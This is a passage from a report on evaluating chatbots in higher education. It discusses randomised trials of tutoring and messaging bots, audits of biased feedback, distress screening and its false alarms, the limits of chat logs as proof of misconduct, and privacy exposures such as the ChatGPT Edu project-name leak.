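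Gallegos expected this, so he assigned only a third of students to the encouragement group to limit spillovers, and asked in both surveys how students had heard about the assistant or the advice. In the first trial, 8% of the control group had learned of it from a classmate, but 52% had found it on the course website. The website was therefore a bigger reason than word of mouth for the small difference between the groups.

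Spillovers can also make a tool look better than it is. If students with a tutor spend less time helping their classmates, the control group may do worse, which widens the gap between the groups without anyone learning more. A comparison within the class would also leave out benefits that both groups share, such as the extra time an instructor could have for everyone if the tutor answers routine questions.

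Assigning whole sections avoids most of these problems but gives less precise estimates. Friends in different sections may still share notes or a chatbot's answers. A department mainly worried about students sharing the tool should assign sections if it has enough of them. If it has only five or six, it should assign individuals and ask both groups what they heard from classmates.

### Testing one version of a tutor against another

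Comparing two versions of a tutor is the easiest kind of trial to defend to students, and software can assign the versions automatically. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) describes a trial at EPFL, a university in Switzerland, in which researchers randomly gave students in a robotics course one of two AI tutors for three lab sessions. Students took a test on the material before and after each 75-minute programming session. They then spent three weeks on a team project in which they could use a chatbot without either tutor's scaffolding. This last stage is useful because it can show whether students keep any good habits once the tutor no longer enforces them. But they worked in teams of four, so they may have picked up habits from teammates who had used the other version.

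*Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (2025) reports two trials in an online data science course at the University of Michigan. Both compared versions of a system that gives AI hints and can ask students to reflect on their work. The first trial varied whether the system asked for reflection and whether it did so before or after the hint. The second varied the type of guidance in the reflection prompts. As the title suggests, teachers face an awkward choice if reflection makes a tool less pleasant to use. The course had 74 students in the first trial and 102 in the second. Even with only two equal groups, trials of these sizes can reliably detect only differences in learning of at least about 0.65 and 0.55 standard deviations, respectively, and two versions of the same tutor are unlikely to differ by that much.

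A larger trial suggests how large a difference is realistic. Every student in a five-month after-school Python course had the same AI tutor. Half worked through practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard, while for the other half the software chose each problem based on the student's progress, according to The Hechinger Report. AEI, an American think tank, reports that students with the personalised order scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam taken without AI. Some estimates equate this to six to nine months of schooling, but that comparison makes the gain sound much larger than it is. It would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 56th percentile.

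A department would need about 1,400 students to detect a difference of that size reliably, even if it assigned them individually. Few courses are that large, but a department could run the same two versions in several courses or over several years and combine the results. It would have to keep the underlying model the same throughout, or at least change it for both versions at once.

Universities can also randomise instruction in how to use AI. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) describes a compulsory programming course in which students received one of four lessons, ranging from a brief reminder to an exercise in writing prompts with automated feedback. Brief instruction improved how students prompted AI for learning. Students took the tests before and straight after the lesson at home and could use chatbots. A test six weeks later was an optional part of the final exam, so which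 students skipped it could affect that comparison.

Software companies often run randomised trials, which they call *A/B tests*, on measures that change quickly. *Learning to Prompt* (2026) compared a fixed system prompt with one that adapts to the student on a tutoring platform for high schools. The researchers measured how often a session led to formal practice and how accurately students then answered. These measures help show whether a prompt change is working, but students could do better on the exercises without learning more. The analysis also left out sessions with only one exchange, so it would not show whether one prompt led more students to leave after the first reply.

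The 656 sessions came from 359 students, and sessions by the same student are not independent, just as students in the same class are not. The researchers rightly assigned each student to one version for all sessions. If they had randomised each session separately, a student might have learned good habits from one version and used them in sessions with the other, which would have reduced the measured difference between the two.

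## Randomised trials of messaging chatbots

Messaging bots are easier to evaluate than tutoring chatbots in one way, because the actions they prompt, such as registering for classes, leave a dated entry in the university's records. They were also in use years before the generative tutors in the trials above, so researchers have had time to follow students through a whole degree.

### Planned messages and stored answers

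CSUNny at Northridge and Pounce at Georgia State both run on software from Mainstay. Unlike generative chatbots, they do not compose their own replies. Staff write the planned messages and decide whether each goes to everyone or only to certain students, such as those who have not registered. When a student texts a question, the software looks for the closest match in a store of questions with approved answers. If the match is good enough, it sends the stored answer immediately. Otherwise it passes the question to a staff member, whose reply goes to the student and into the store.

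When the bot can't match a question to an answer, a person adds one, and the share of questions that still need a person shows whether the store of answers is improving. In a pilot for a politics course at Georgia State, the bot often mistook questions about course deadlines for questions about university ones, such as the date for financial aid forms. The teaching assistant spent the following summer adding answers specific to the course. Meyer, Page and colleagues (2026) report in *Let's Chat* that after the pilot, monitoring typically took the teaching assistant less than two hours a week.

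The software passes a question to staff only when it can't match it to an answer, so if it picks the wrong answer with high confidence, staff may never find out. A bot limited to approved answers can't invent a deadline, for example, but it can still send last year's. In the Georgia State courses, assistants read every reply daily, including the high-confidence ones. A team serving a whole campus would struggle to read them all, but it could read a random sample each week.

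### Four years at Northridge

In *Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence*, Mata, Russell and Page (2026) followed students who entered California State University, Northridge, in 2018 and 2019. The university randomly assigned 4,361 of them to receive a chatbot's messages and 4,347 to receive only the usual emails and notices. During the pandemic, it extended the chatbot to most other students but not to the control group, so the comparison lasted four years for both entering classes.

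On 31 July 2018, staff texted a reminder to students who had not yet registered for autumn classes. By 16 August, 31.5% of similar students in the control group had registered, and the rate was 34 percentage points higher among students who got the text. Staff sent a second reminder the next day. By 15 September, 97.7% of the control group had registered and the gap had shrunk to 2 points, or about six students out of roughly 300.

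The reminders mostly led students to register earlier, and nearly all of them would have registered anyway. Earlier registration still has some value, because it gives students more time to arrange financial aid and helps the university plan its staffing. But a university that checked registrations only in August would have greatly overestimated how many students the reminders kept from missing the semester.

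Texts about Early Start, a summer programme that prepares new students for college work, appeared to raise enrolment by 11 percentage points after one message and 20 after a second. These figures are less reliable. The published standard errors imply that only about a quarter of the 1,263 students were in the group that got the texts, although the trial split the class in half. Adjusting for students' backgrounds also lowered the second estimate from 25 points to 20, a change that would be unlikely if the groups had been formed purely at random.

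The researchers found no effect on any of the longer-term outcomes. The last column of the table gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Control group | Difference with the bot | Compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled in the eighth semester | 67.6% | +0.4 points | −1.6 to +2.4 |
| Graduated by the end of the fourth year | 19.0% | +0.5 points | −1.1 to +2.1 |
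| Credits earned by the eighth semester | 79.7 | −0.8 | −2.5 to +0.9 |
| Grade average by the eighth semester (out of 4) | 2.30 | −0.01 | −0.07 to +0.05 |

Mata and colleagues calculate that the trial could detect effects as small as 0.05 SD, or about 2 percentage points in the graduation rate. That rules out a large benefit but not a gain of 1 point, which would mean about 44 more graduates among the students who got the messages and could easily justify an inexpensive tool.

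Students in the control group may have heard about the messages from friends. The Northridge team could not measure this, but *Examining the Relationship Between Randomization Strategies and Contamination in Higher Education Interventions* (Mata, Meyer and Page, 2026) measured it in a chemistry course at Georgia State. About 30% of the texted students who answered a survey said they had shared messages with classmates, and 10% of control students reported receiving any. Even if 30% of Northridge's control group had got the full benefit second-hand, the upper limit of the effect on graduation would rise only from about 2 percentage points to 3.

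The trial also cannot show whether the texts stopped admitted students from dropping out over the summer. The bot began texting students in the spring before they arrived, but the analysis included only those who enrolled for the first semester. In an earlier trial at Georgia State, Page and Gehlbach found that such messages raised on-time enrolment by 3.3 percentage points.

### What opt-outs and replies measure

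No more than 4% of Northridge students opted out of the messages in any year. Mata and colleagues take this as a sign that students find the bot useful even when they don't reply. Emily Russell, one of the researchers and a faculty liaison for the bot, suggested in EdTech Magazine's *How Universities Can Use AI Chatbots to Connect with Students* (2023) that students who don't reply still notice that people on campus want to help, and that this feeling of belonging strongly predicts retention. The trial found no improvement in retention and did not measure belonging.

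A low opt-out rate mainly shows that few students disliked the messages enough to stop them. The rest may have valued the messages, ignored them or forgotten that they could opt out. In April 2023, a text asked newly admitted students whether they planned to enrol and reminded them that they could opt out. A couple of hundred students opted out, about 2% of those who received the text. Some had probably chosen another university, but this suggests that opt-out rates depend partly on how often students are reminded that they can opt out.

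Opt-out rates also depend on the choices students are offered. Georgia State's campus bot let students pause messages for two weeks or stop them permanently. In *Conditions under which college students can be responsive to text-based nudging*, Page, Meyer and colleagues (2023) report that over a year about 5% of one group stopped the messages and another 8% paused them. Counting only permanent opt-outs would have missed most of the students who stopped or paused messages.

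Reply rates miss students who act on a message without answering it. The registration reminder at Northridge, for example, worked without needing a reply. Messages that invited a reply got one from an average of about 5% of recipients, excluding messages that nobody answered. Surveys asking students whether they planned to return in the autumn got replies from about 45%. The rate depends so heavily on the question that staff should compare it only between messages that ask the same thing.

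A high reply rate doesn't show that a bot works. In the courses Meyer and colleagues studied, students who texted back at least once finished with grades about 8.5 points higher than those who never did, after adjustment for their backgrounds. But students who keep up with a course are probably also more likely to answer its texts.

Replies are most useful for their content. Georgia State's two-year campuses asked students why they had not registered for the autumn, and about 20% answered. Of those who answered, nearly half planned to register later, and 17% were unsure which classes to take, a problem an adviser can solve.

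To find out whether students value the service, staff could text a random sample once a year and ask them to reply 1 to keep the messages or 2 to stop them. Both choices take the same effort, and staff can report non-respondents separately instead of counting them as satisfied.

### One office in charge, records in many

Anyone at Northridge with students' email addresses can write to them, but one communications specialist in the registrar's office wrote and sent all of the bot's messages. Mata and colleagues conclude that a central office is essential to keep such a service going. Their conclusion seems sensible, but it rests on observation and conversations with staff at one university, which did not try another arrangement.

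The information needed to target messages was spread across offices. Before the chatbot could remind students who had not applied for federal financial aid, the financial aid office had to send a list to the registrar's office, which passed the relevant names to the chatbot team. In 2018–19, 36% of the 82 messages went to selected students. By 2022–23, this had fallen to 6% of 61 messages, or about four.

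The researchers attribute the fall partly to the effort of sharing data between offices. Staff also pointed to the pandemic, when more of the information was relevant to everyone. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation, because the share had already fallen to 15% in 2019–20, and that year was more than half over when the pandemic began.

The decline matters because the evidence is strongest for targeted messages. Page and colleagues ran two trials with about 25,000 students on Georgia State's four-year and two-year campuses. On the two-year campuses, general encouragement to see an adviser had no effect, but telling students about a specific account hold that would stop them from registering raised the share who visited an adviser from 54% to about 61%. Northridge had largely stopped sending messages of this kind by the end of its trial, so its four-year result mainly measures the effect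 of general announcements. More targeting might not have raised grades, though, because Georgia State targeted its messages where it could and found no effect on grades or credits.

The Northridge team also lacked the records to evaluate most of the targeted messages, including the financial aid reminders. They could evaluate only two sets, both from the first year. Such an evaluation requires records of which students in *both* groups met the criteria on the day of the message, and what those students did next.

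Before sending each message, staff should save the full list of students it applies to, including those in the control group. The list is difficult to reconstruct later, because a student who files a form the next day disappears from the list of those who haven't. Once every student has the bot, staff can still test a message by sending it a week late to a randomly chosen tenth of the list, provided no deadline falls within that week.

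### Messages from a course

Georgia State used the same technology in two large online courses, American Government and Microeconomics. In the trials Meyer and colleagues describe, half of the 2,483 students received two or three texts a week about their course. The texts listed upcoming work, pointed out missing assignments and recommended tutoring. The control group still had their instructors' emails and the campus bot, so the trials measured what the course texts added.

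The messages raised the share of students who earned an A or B by 4 percentage points, from 61%. The average final grade rose by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.6 to 4.2), but this could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, by Meyer, Page and colleagues (2023), reported a larger gain of 5 to 6 percentage points in the share with a B or higher. It also reported that fewer students dropped the course, but the 2026 version finds no clear overall effect on dropping.

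The abstract says that the messages increased final grades, but the results are less certain than that. The researchers had preregistered the average grade and the pass rate among their main outcomes, and neither changed clearly. They tested eight grade outcomes, and after correction for that number, the p-value for earning a B or higher was 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The messages probably helped some students, but a department should not count on a gain of 4 points.

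Higher grades may not mean that students learned more. In Microeconomics, students who got the texts completed more practice quizzes, which counted towards the grade. Across both courses, attendance at tutoring rose by about 2 points from a low base, but this explained only about a tenth of the increase in A and B grades. Microeconomics had no exams that measured what students knew apart from their coursework. American Government had supervised multiple-choice exams, but the researchers found no difference between the groups on its graded work, including the exams.

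Most of the gain in Microeconomics was among women, whose final grades rose by 7 points, while men's did not change. The difference is large, but it did not appear in American Government, and the researchers compared many groups. Another trial should confirm it before a university acts on it.

### Why course messages might do more

The most obvious explanation is that course messages are about the work that determines the grade. A reminder about a financial aid form can keep a student enrolled, but it doesn't help the student finish a missing essay.

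Course messages are also easier to target. The teaching assistant could see in the gradebook who had missed an assignment and text those students the same week, without asking another office for a list. Students may also trust a message more when it comes from their own course. Page and colleagues suggest that messages work best when they come from a trusted sender, fit the student's situation and concern a specific, required task. The two sets of trials are consistent with this, but neither varied these features separately.

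The courses were also chosen because they seemed likely to benefit. They were large and online, and many students had failed or withdrawn from them in the past. Meyer and colleagues expect smaller effects, or none, in courses where most students already do well or the professor already sends many personal reminders.

The results may differ partly because the Georgia State trial measured grades in a single course and the Northridge trial measured first-semester averages. The changes in letter grades at Georgia State amount to roughly 0.1 grade points on a four-point scale. A gain of that size in one of five courses would raise the semester average by 0.02. The Northridge trial could reliably detect only changes of about 0.06 or more, so it would have missed a benefit of this size in one course but probably detected the same benefit in all five.

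A university could test the explanation directly by randomly assigning students to receive campus messages, course messages or both, then comparing their results in the same courses.

### What a longer follow-up adds

The benefit at Georgia State does not seem to have extended beyond the course. Students who got the texts did no better in their other courses that semester and were no more likely to take another course in the subject the next term. They apparently followed the advice for one course without developing habits they used elsewhere. A one-semester trial cannot show whether several such courses would help a student graduate.

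At Northridge, an encouraging early result faded. EdTech Magazine's *What Impact Do Chatbots Have on Student Success in Higher Ed?* (2023) reported that three years after the bot's launch, students with access to it were significantly more likely to be still enrolled, and that 5.6% of them had already graduated, compared with 3.6% of students without access. With both entering classes and a fourth year of data, the difference in graduation rates was half a percentage point and far from significant. The early difference may have been chance, or the bot may have helped a few students finish sooner while the others caught up, as happened with registration.

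A drawback of long trials is that the deployment changes while they run. Students who entered Northridge in 2018 at first received many targeted reminders from the bot, and later mostly announcements. The four-year result averages over both approaches, so the university cannot tell from it whether continuing the original one would have worked better.

The next large study will cover more courses and follow students beyond the final grade. *TEACH ME*, a University of Central Florida project page, describes trials of course chatbots in first-year mathematics and English, with outcomes that include retention and completion. Georgia State University plans to involve more than 21,000 students at four sites over five terms, and to analyse the costs. The trials randomise groups of students instead of individuals, which limits the sharing of messages but makes the results less precise.

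## Finding ethical problems: unfair treatment, distress, privacy and misconduct

The trials at Northridge and Georgia State measured averages over thousands of students. An average can look fine even when a chatbot gives some students weaker feedback, misses a student who is in danger, or reveals what another student is working on. These problems are rare or affect small groups, so a university has to search for them in other ways.

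### Same essay, different student

Students see only their own feedback, so they can't know whether a classmate would have got something better. In a *paired audit*, the auditor makes that comparison by sending the chatbot two messages that are identical except for one detail about the student, such as a name, dialect or background. If the replies differ consistently, that detail must be the cause.

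In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) ran such an audit on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth-graders. They asked four language models to comment on each essay as a teacher would, first with no information about the student and then with one added sentence, such as "The student is Hispanic / Latino." For each description of the student, they identified the 20 words that most distinguished the feedback and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topic.

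| Label | Some of its typical words | Share without a label | Change with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated | let's, great, love | 5.8% | +4.3 points |
| English language learner | spelling, verb, correct | 4.9% | +3.8 points |
| Learning disability | easier, shorter, help | 3.3% | +3.3 points |
| Below academic standards | error, grammar, should | 10.6% | +2.4 points |
| Hispanic | cultural, family, English | 1.7% | +2.0 points |
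| Black | powerful, systemic, our | 1.0% | +1.9 points |
| Asian | respect, academic, culture | 2.4% | +1.4 points |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | +0.6 points |

For the same essays, students labelled as English language learners got more comments on spelling and verbs and fewer on evidence and argument. Those labelled Black, Hispanic, Asian, female, unmotivated or learning-disabled got more praise and less criticism than their counterparts. Extra praise can be unfair too, because a student who hears only that an essay is powerful doesn't find out how to improve it.

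Some percentage increase was almost guaranteed, because the researchers chose each set of words for being more common with the label and then counted those words in the same feedback. Choosing the words from half the essays and counting them in the other half would have been cleaner. The prompt also asked for feedback that would best address the student's needs, which encourages a model to use whatever information it has about the student. A student who is learning English may well want help with verbs, but correcting a student's English more often because the student is Hispanic is much harder to defend.

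These figures come from school essays and models that are now old, so they don't show how large the problem is in a current university chatbot. A university chatbot is also more likely to receive a student's name than a label. When Tan and colleagues used names such as Lakisha, Juan and Emily instead of labels, the effects were smaller and less consistent. They still matter for some deployments, such as the course assistant in *Bridging LMS and generative AI*, which retrieved students' names from Canvas, the course platform, to personalise its replies. If a name adds nothing to the teaching, the simplest precaution is not to send it to the model.

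Small details in the student's text can also change the feedback. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) describes an audit that swapped words such as "he" and "she" in essays and found small to medium differences in the feedback. Feedback on the female versions was often more directive, while feedback on the male versions more often suggested what the student could develop. Tan and colleagues found something closer to the reverse, with softer words such as "consider" and "may" more common for students labelled female. The audits changed different things, so both results may be right, but a department can't tell from published studies how gender affects its own chatbot's feedback.

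The typical words for race and gender labels also varied with the assignment. Only 24% to 38% of them were the same for the two essay topics that Tan and colleagues used. A department should therefore audit its chatbot with its own assignments.

To check for unfair treatment, a university could take 300 real questions, remove identifying details and write two versions of each with different names. Replies also vary by chance, so it should send some questions twice unchanged. Two people who can't see the names then judge whether each reply gives a useful hint. Suppose the two versions get the same judgement in 260 pairs. In 28 of the other 40, only the first name gets a useful hint, and in 12 only the second does. The gap is (28 − 12) / 300, or 5.3 percentage points. If names made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven only about 2% of the time.

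Dialect is harder to test, because rewriting a question in another dialect can change its meaning. People who speak the dialect should check each pair of questions before anyone sends them to the chatbot.

A paired audit misses unfairness that arises because groups of students use the chatbot differently. Departments should also compare outcomes by group, such as unaided test marks and the share of questions that the chatbot fails to answer. In the Maryland trial, a comparison like this showed the larger estimated loss for first-generation students. But the groups are often too small for firm conclusions. In a class of 300 with 30 first-generation students, a department could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.54 SD or more. A gap may also predate the chatbot, so the department needs marks from earlier years for comparison.

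### When a sample contains no failures

Biased feedback may affect a large share of replies, but the most serious failures, such as harmful advice to a suicidal student, are rare. Suppose staff read 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no serious failure. The true rate may still be about 1%. At that rate, each conversation has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance that all 300 are sound is:

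0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049, or about 5%

If a random sample of *n* conversations contains no serious failures, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 / *n*. For a sample of 300, that upper limit is 1%, which would mean 500 serious failures a year at a university with 50,000 conversations. To lower the limit to 0.1%, staff would have to read 3,000 conversations without finding a failure, which would take about 150 hours at three minutes each.

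The calculation also assumes that readers notice every failure. If they miss half, the upper limit after 300 conversations is 2%. To find rare failures, a university therefore also needs automated screening, test conversations that try to provoke them, and reports from users.

### Students who tell a study chatbot they are struggling

Students sometimes bring personal problems to chatbots that teachers built for coursework. *Bridging LMS and generative AI* describes a course at Eötvös Loránd University in Hungary in which 120 first-year programming students sent the assistant 14,746 queries in two months. Most were about programming, but one student wrote "I'm just lonely. Can you talk to me?" and another asked how to handle a racist person sitting beside them. The researchers describe such messages only as occasional, and see a potential role for the assistant in emotional support. It is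 safer to conclude that even a programming assistant needs a way to connect students with people.

Figures for general chatbots give a rough idea of how often students might disclose a crisis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same rate applied to 20,000 students using a campus assistant in a given week, about 30 would have such conversations. A bot that only answers questions about one course should have fewer of these conversations. OpenAI also estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a random sample of 300 messages would have only a 14% chance of including at least one.

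Software can search every message, but it may miss students who express distress indirectly. Tang (2026), in *New AI-Driven Tools for Enhancing Campus Well-being*, found that conventional classifiers and a language model specialised in mental health relied heavily on explicit mental health terms, none of which the lonely programming student used. Signs of risk can also be spread over several messages, as OpenAI acknowledges in later work, so screening one message at a time will miss some of them.

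Once the software flags a message, it has to reach someone who can help. Two companies describe how their systems do this:

- Mainstay's *40% of students don’t get assistance for their mental health issues* explains that college staff largely decide which topics count as sensitive. The company, whose software runs the bots at Northridge and Georgia State, says that a flagged message reaches staff in under five seconds.
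- CollegeVine sends an email to an address the college chooses, which can be a separate inbox for crises. The email gives the reason for the alert and the contact details on the student's record, and always marks the case as critical. The college also chooses the exact words the bot uses with a student in distress.

Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone reads the alert promptly. An alert that arrives within five seconds at 2 a.m. may go unread until morning. The bot should therefore immediately give the student an emergency number and say whether anyone is on duty.

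Follow-up also takes a lot of staff time. *UH AI Chatbots drive early intervention, surpass 100,000 student messages* (2026) reports that the University of Hawaiʻi's messaging bots flagged 1,924 students for staff follow-up between January and early April. The bots ask about academic and financial needs as well as wellness, so most of these cases were probably not crises. The university also reports that the bots saved staff 165 hours by answering routine questions. If those hours cover the same period, follow-ups averaging more than about five minutes each would have taken more staff time than the bots saved. The follow-ups may still have been worthwhile, but a university should plan staff time for them before it turns on the alerts.

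### Most flags are false alarms

Suppose a screen checks 10,000 conversations, 50 of which show a real risk. It catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| No real risk | 9,950 | 199 | 9,751 |
| **All** | **10,000** | **244** | **9,756** |

Only 45 of the 244 flags, about 18%, identify a real risk. Conversations without a real risk outnumber those with one by 199 to 1, so even the screen's small error rate produces many false alarms.

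The share of flags that are correct, called the *positive predictive value*, falls as the problem becomes rarer. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) projects this share for three screening models at different rates of crisis messages. If 5 in 10,000 conversations showed a real risk, about 2% of the flags in the example would be correct. A university should therefore ask a vendor how often the product wrongly flags ordinary student messages, which is hard to judge from a high accuracy figure on a test set full of crises.

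Monitoring software in American schools has produced many false alarms. In Lawrence, Kansas, a product called Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 that came from homework, according to an Associated Press analysis published by Fortune (2025). This is a better result than in the example, but the figures don't include students in danger whom the software missed. University students also write about suicide, violence and abuse for courses in literature, law, nursing and psychology, so their homework is likely to cause false alarms too.

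If a trained person takes ten minutes to read each of the 244 flagged conversations, reading them all takes about 41 hours. If the 10,000 conversations come from one month, that is roughly a quarter of a full-time job, not counting time spent contacting students. The university also needs staff to cover nights, holidays and the weeks before exams, when use of study chatbots rises sharply.

Reducing false alarms would help with this workload much more than catching more real cases. If the screen wrongly flagged 0.5% of ordinary conversations instead of 2%, it would raise about 95 flags, and 47% would be real. If it caught all 50 real cases but still wrongly flagged 2%, only 20% would be real. But a screen that flags fewer conversations usually misses more students in danger. Since a missed case may end in a death, it is generally better to accept the false alarms and pay people to read them.

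The response to a flagged message should depend on how certain staff are. The bot can show crisis contacts to everyone it flags, because an unnecessary phone number does little harm. A trained person should then read the surrounding messages, if the university has a legal basis for doing so. A second reader is useful in doubtful cases because experts can disagree. Clinicians who assessed ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Staff shouldn't wait for a second reader if a student may be in immediate danger.

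More than four in five flagged students in the example are not at risk, so the first contact should be an offer of help. Someone from student support could write that a recent message suggested the student might be having a hard time, and ask how things are going. The sender should not be the student's teacher, because the teacher also marks their work. Staff should not contact the student's family without the student's agreement, except in an emergency. Newsday reports that in North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate said a Gaggle alert about self-harm had led to a school student being outed to their family. An article in Times Higher Education warns that chatbot behaviour some students find welcoming can feel like surveillance to others.

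The screen in the example missed five of the 50 students at risk, so a student it doesn't flag may still be at risk. Staff should act when a teacher or friend is worried about a student, even if the chatbot has raised no alert.

### A log is weak proof of misconduct

False alarms also matter when a teacher searches the logs for forbidden help. Suppose 10 of 200 students broke the rules by having a chatbot write a piece of work. If the search catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag 8 students who broke the rules and about 10 who did not, so more than half of the accusations would be false.

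Real screens may do much worse. The Sydney measure of assignment dependency, for example, raised false alarms. Kobler and colleagues found that students rarely pasted in assignment text, so searching for the exact words of an assignment would instead miss most students who ask for answers.

Reading a conversation is more informative than relying on a score. It may show that someone using the student's account asked for a complete solution to question 3 at 10.40 p.m. and got one. If the student submitted the same solution with the same unusual mistake, a teacher has good reason to ask about it. But the log leaves several questions open:

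- Someone else may have used the account.
- The student may have finished the work already and asked for a solution to compare with it.
- The student may have asked for a hint and received the answer, since bots sometimes give answers away even when teachers have instructed them not to.
- The rules may have allowed this kind of help, or may have been unclear.

Logs are an unfair way to enforce rules because they only cover use of the university's chatbot. A student with an empty log may have used a private account or asked a friend. If students learn that teachers search the logs for misconduct, some will probably switch to other tools. The university would then lose information about how students study and might miss messages from students in distress.

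Teachers often can't read students' chatbot logs. According to the University of Colorado's *ChatGPT Edu* page on data transparency, the university can't see individual conversations and collects only account details and usage data. At Duke University, teachers can't access students' ChatGPT Edu conversations, and anyone who wants student data needs high-level approval. Usage data may show that a student used the chatbot the night before a deadline, but not what the student used it for.

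A fairer use of a log is to decide whether to talk to a student. The student should see the whole conversation, not just the flagged message, and have a chance to explain it. Asking the student to explain the work or solve a similar problem without AI gives better evidence of what they can do, although nerves may make this hard for a student who didn't cheat. Teachers can also use logs with names removed. If many students ask for a full solution to the same question, it may need clearer instructions or more preparation in class.

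### How ChatGPT Edu exposed project names

Usage data can reveal a lot even when conversations are private. In March, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Edu feature reveals researchers’ project metadata across universities (exclusive)* that thousands of people at several universities could see information about their colleagues' projects. The information came from Codex Cloud, a ChatGPT Edu tool that works on code stored in GitHub, an online service for storing and sharing software projects. Users who connected a private project apparently didn't realise how much others at their university would see.

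Luc Rocher, an associate professor at the University of Oxford, discovered that it was possible to see which projects people had worked on with ChatGPT, how many times they had used it for each and when they had started. From this, Rocher worked out that an Oxford student was using OpenAI's tools on an article for submission, which the student confirmed. A suspicious colleague might have taken the same data as evidence of misconduct, although the data didn't show whether the student had broken any rule.

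Only members of the same university could view the information, and nobody gained access to private code without permission. But a project's name can reveal an unpublished idea, a commercial partner or a sensitive research topic. Rocher reported the problem to Oxford and OpenAI, and went to the press after finding their response inadequate.

The University of Oxford's *Codex and ChatGPT Work* now lists what colleagues can see if a user shares a Codex Cloud environment with the university. The list includes the user's name and login, the name of the connected project even if it is private, the number of tasks and the date of creation. Users can hide all this by choosing "Only You". The explanation helps only those who read it before they create an environment, so a private default would protect more people.

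Staff can look for such problems with test accounts. They might create a student account and a staff account, connect a private project with an invented name to the student account, and check what the staff account can see. Repeating the test after each major update would take a few minutes. The test would have found this exposure without anyone looking at a real student's data.

Conversation logs need even more protection than usage data. The University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) describes research showing that casual questions can reveal a user's travel, opinions and personal circumstances, so removing names from a log doesn't make it anonymous.

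Screening for distress creates another risk because it gathers the most sensitive messages in one place. Gaggle saved a screenshot for each alert, and anyone with the link could open it without a password. School officials accidentally gave reporters such links, according to Fortune (2025). Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, and says emergency contacts need faster access before then. A university can reduce the risk by leaving the message text out of alerts and requiring staff to log in to read it. It should also delete false alarms soon after someone has checked them.

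A chatbot connected to other campus software also depends on the security of that software. In May 2026, hackers stole about 275 million records from some 8,800 institutions by attacking the company behind Canvas, according to The Daily Nexus' *What Canvas knows about you* (2026). Although Canvas is not an AI service, the theft is a good reason to give a chatbot only the student records it needs, because hackers could steal any extra copies.

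### What users report that transcripts miss

A user noticed and reported the Codex problem before Oxford or OpenAI announced it. Users can also describe failures that leave no trace in a conversation log. Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues built a browser extension that collects such reports (*MonitrLLM*, 2026). Users describe the purpose of a ChatGPT conversation and how it went, rate it from 1 to 5 and add a link to the transcript.

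In a two-week trial, 26 American college students submitted 206 reports, and the researchers could analyse 194 of them. Two researchers read each report and its transcript. They counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's comments or rating suggested that it had not met the student's goal.

| Main problem | Conversations | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT misunderstood the request | 15 | 2.80 |
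| Student dissatisfied, reason unclear | 11 | 3.18 |
| Repeated attempts led nowhere | 10 | 2.60 |
| Factual errors | 7 | 3.57 |
| ChatGPT could not do the task | 1 | 4.00 |
| Poor or missing sources | 1 | 4.00 |
| **Any failure** | **45** | **3.02** |
| No failure | 149 | 4.54 |

The average rating was 4.19, yet 23% of the conversations had failed. Students gave only 12 conversations a 1 or 2, so counting low ratings would have missed at least 33 of the 45 failures. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 and wrote that the answers were "helpful, but wasn't accurate about 10% of the time". Ojewale and colleagues saw nothing in the transcript that marked the conversation as a failure.

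Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30% of the time, compared with 12% of those with a single request. The researchers treat long conversations as a sign of difficulty, whereas the engagement score from Sydney rises with the number of turns. Each interpretation may fit some conversations, since a poor first answer leads to more messages, but so does a hard programming task or curiosity. Long conversations are worth reading, but length alone is not evidence of a good or bad result.

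The failure rate does not apply to students' use of ChatGPT in general, because the participants chose which conversations to report and the researchers asked for those worth reflecting on. Students also can't report mistakes they don't notice, so probably more than seven conversations contained factual errors. Few students would report biased feedback, since they never see what someone else would have received.

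The trial also provides no evidence on whether students would report a crisis or a privacy problem, because the researchers told them not to submit sensitive conversations. A university that wants such reports needs a private form that goes to trained staff, not the course teacher. The form should let students leave out their name, and explain that staff can't contact them if they do. It should also let them describe what happened without attaching the conversation.

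When a student wants to attach a transcript, the software should save a copy immediately. Ojewale and colleagues had to leave out 12 reports because the links to the transcripts had stopped working. They also let students delete their reports at any time, which may make people more willing to submit them.

The number of reports can rise because the chatbot has got worse or because more students have heard about the form. Ojewale and colleagues suggest also collecting a random sample of conversations from consenting users. If staff ask those users the same questions about what they wanted and whether they got it, they can compare the sample's failure rate from month to month. They can use the voluntary reports to find problems too rare to appear in the sample.

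## Consent, privacy and legal duties when conversations are read

Someone has to read students' conversations with a chatbot to find out how often it gives away answers, or to check an LLM judge against human readers. But students who know their conversations are read may ask fewer questions, avoid questions that make them look weak, or move to a private chatbot where the university cannot see what they write.

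Such a move would also distort the figures. Suppose 60 of 200 students regularly ask a course's tutoring chatbot for full solutions. The department announces that teachers will read the logs, and 30 of the 60 switch to private accounts. The logs now cover 170 students, 30 of whom regularly ask for full solutions, so the recorded rate has fallen from 30% to 18% although nobody has changed how they study.

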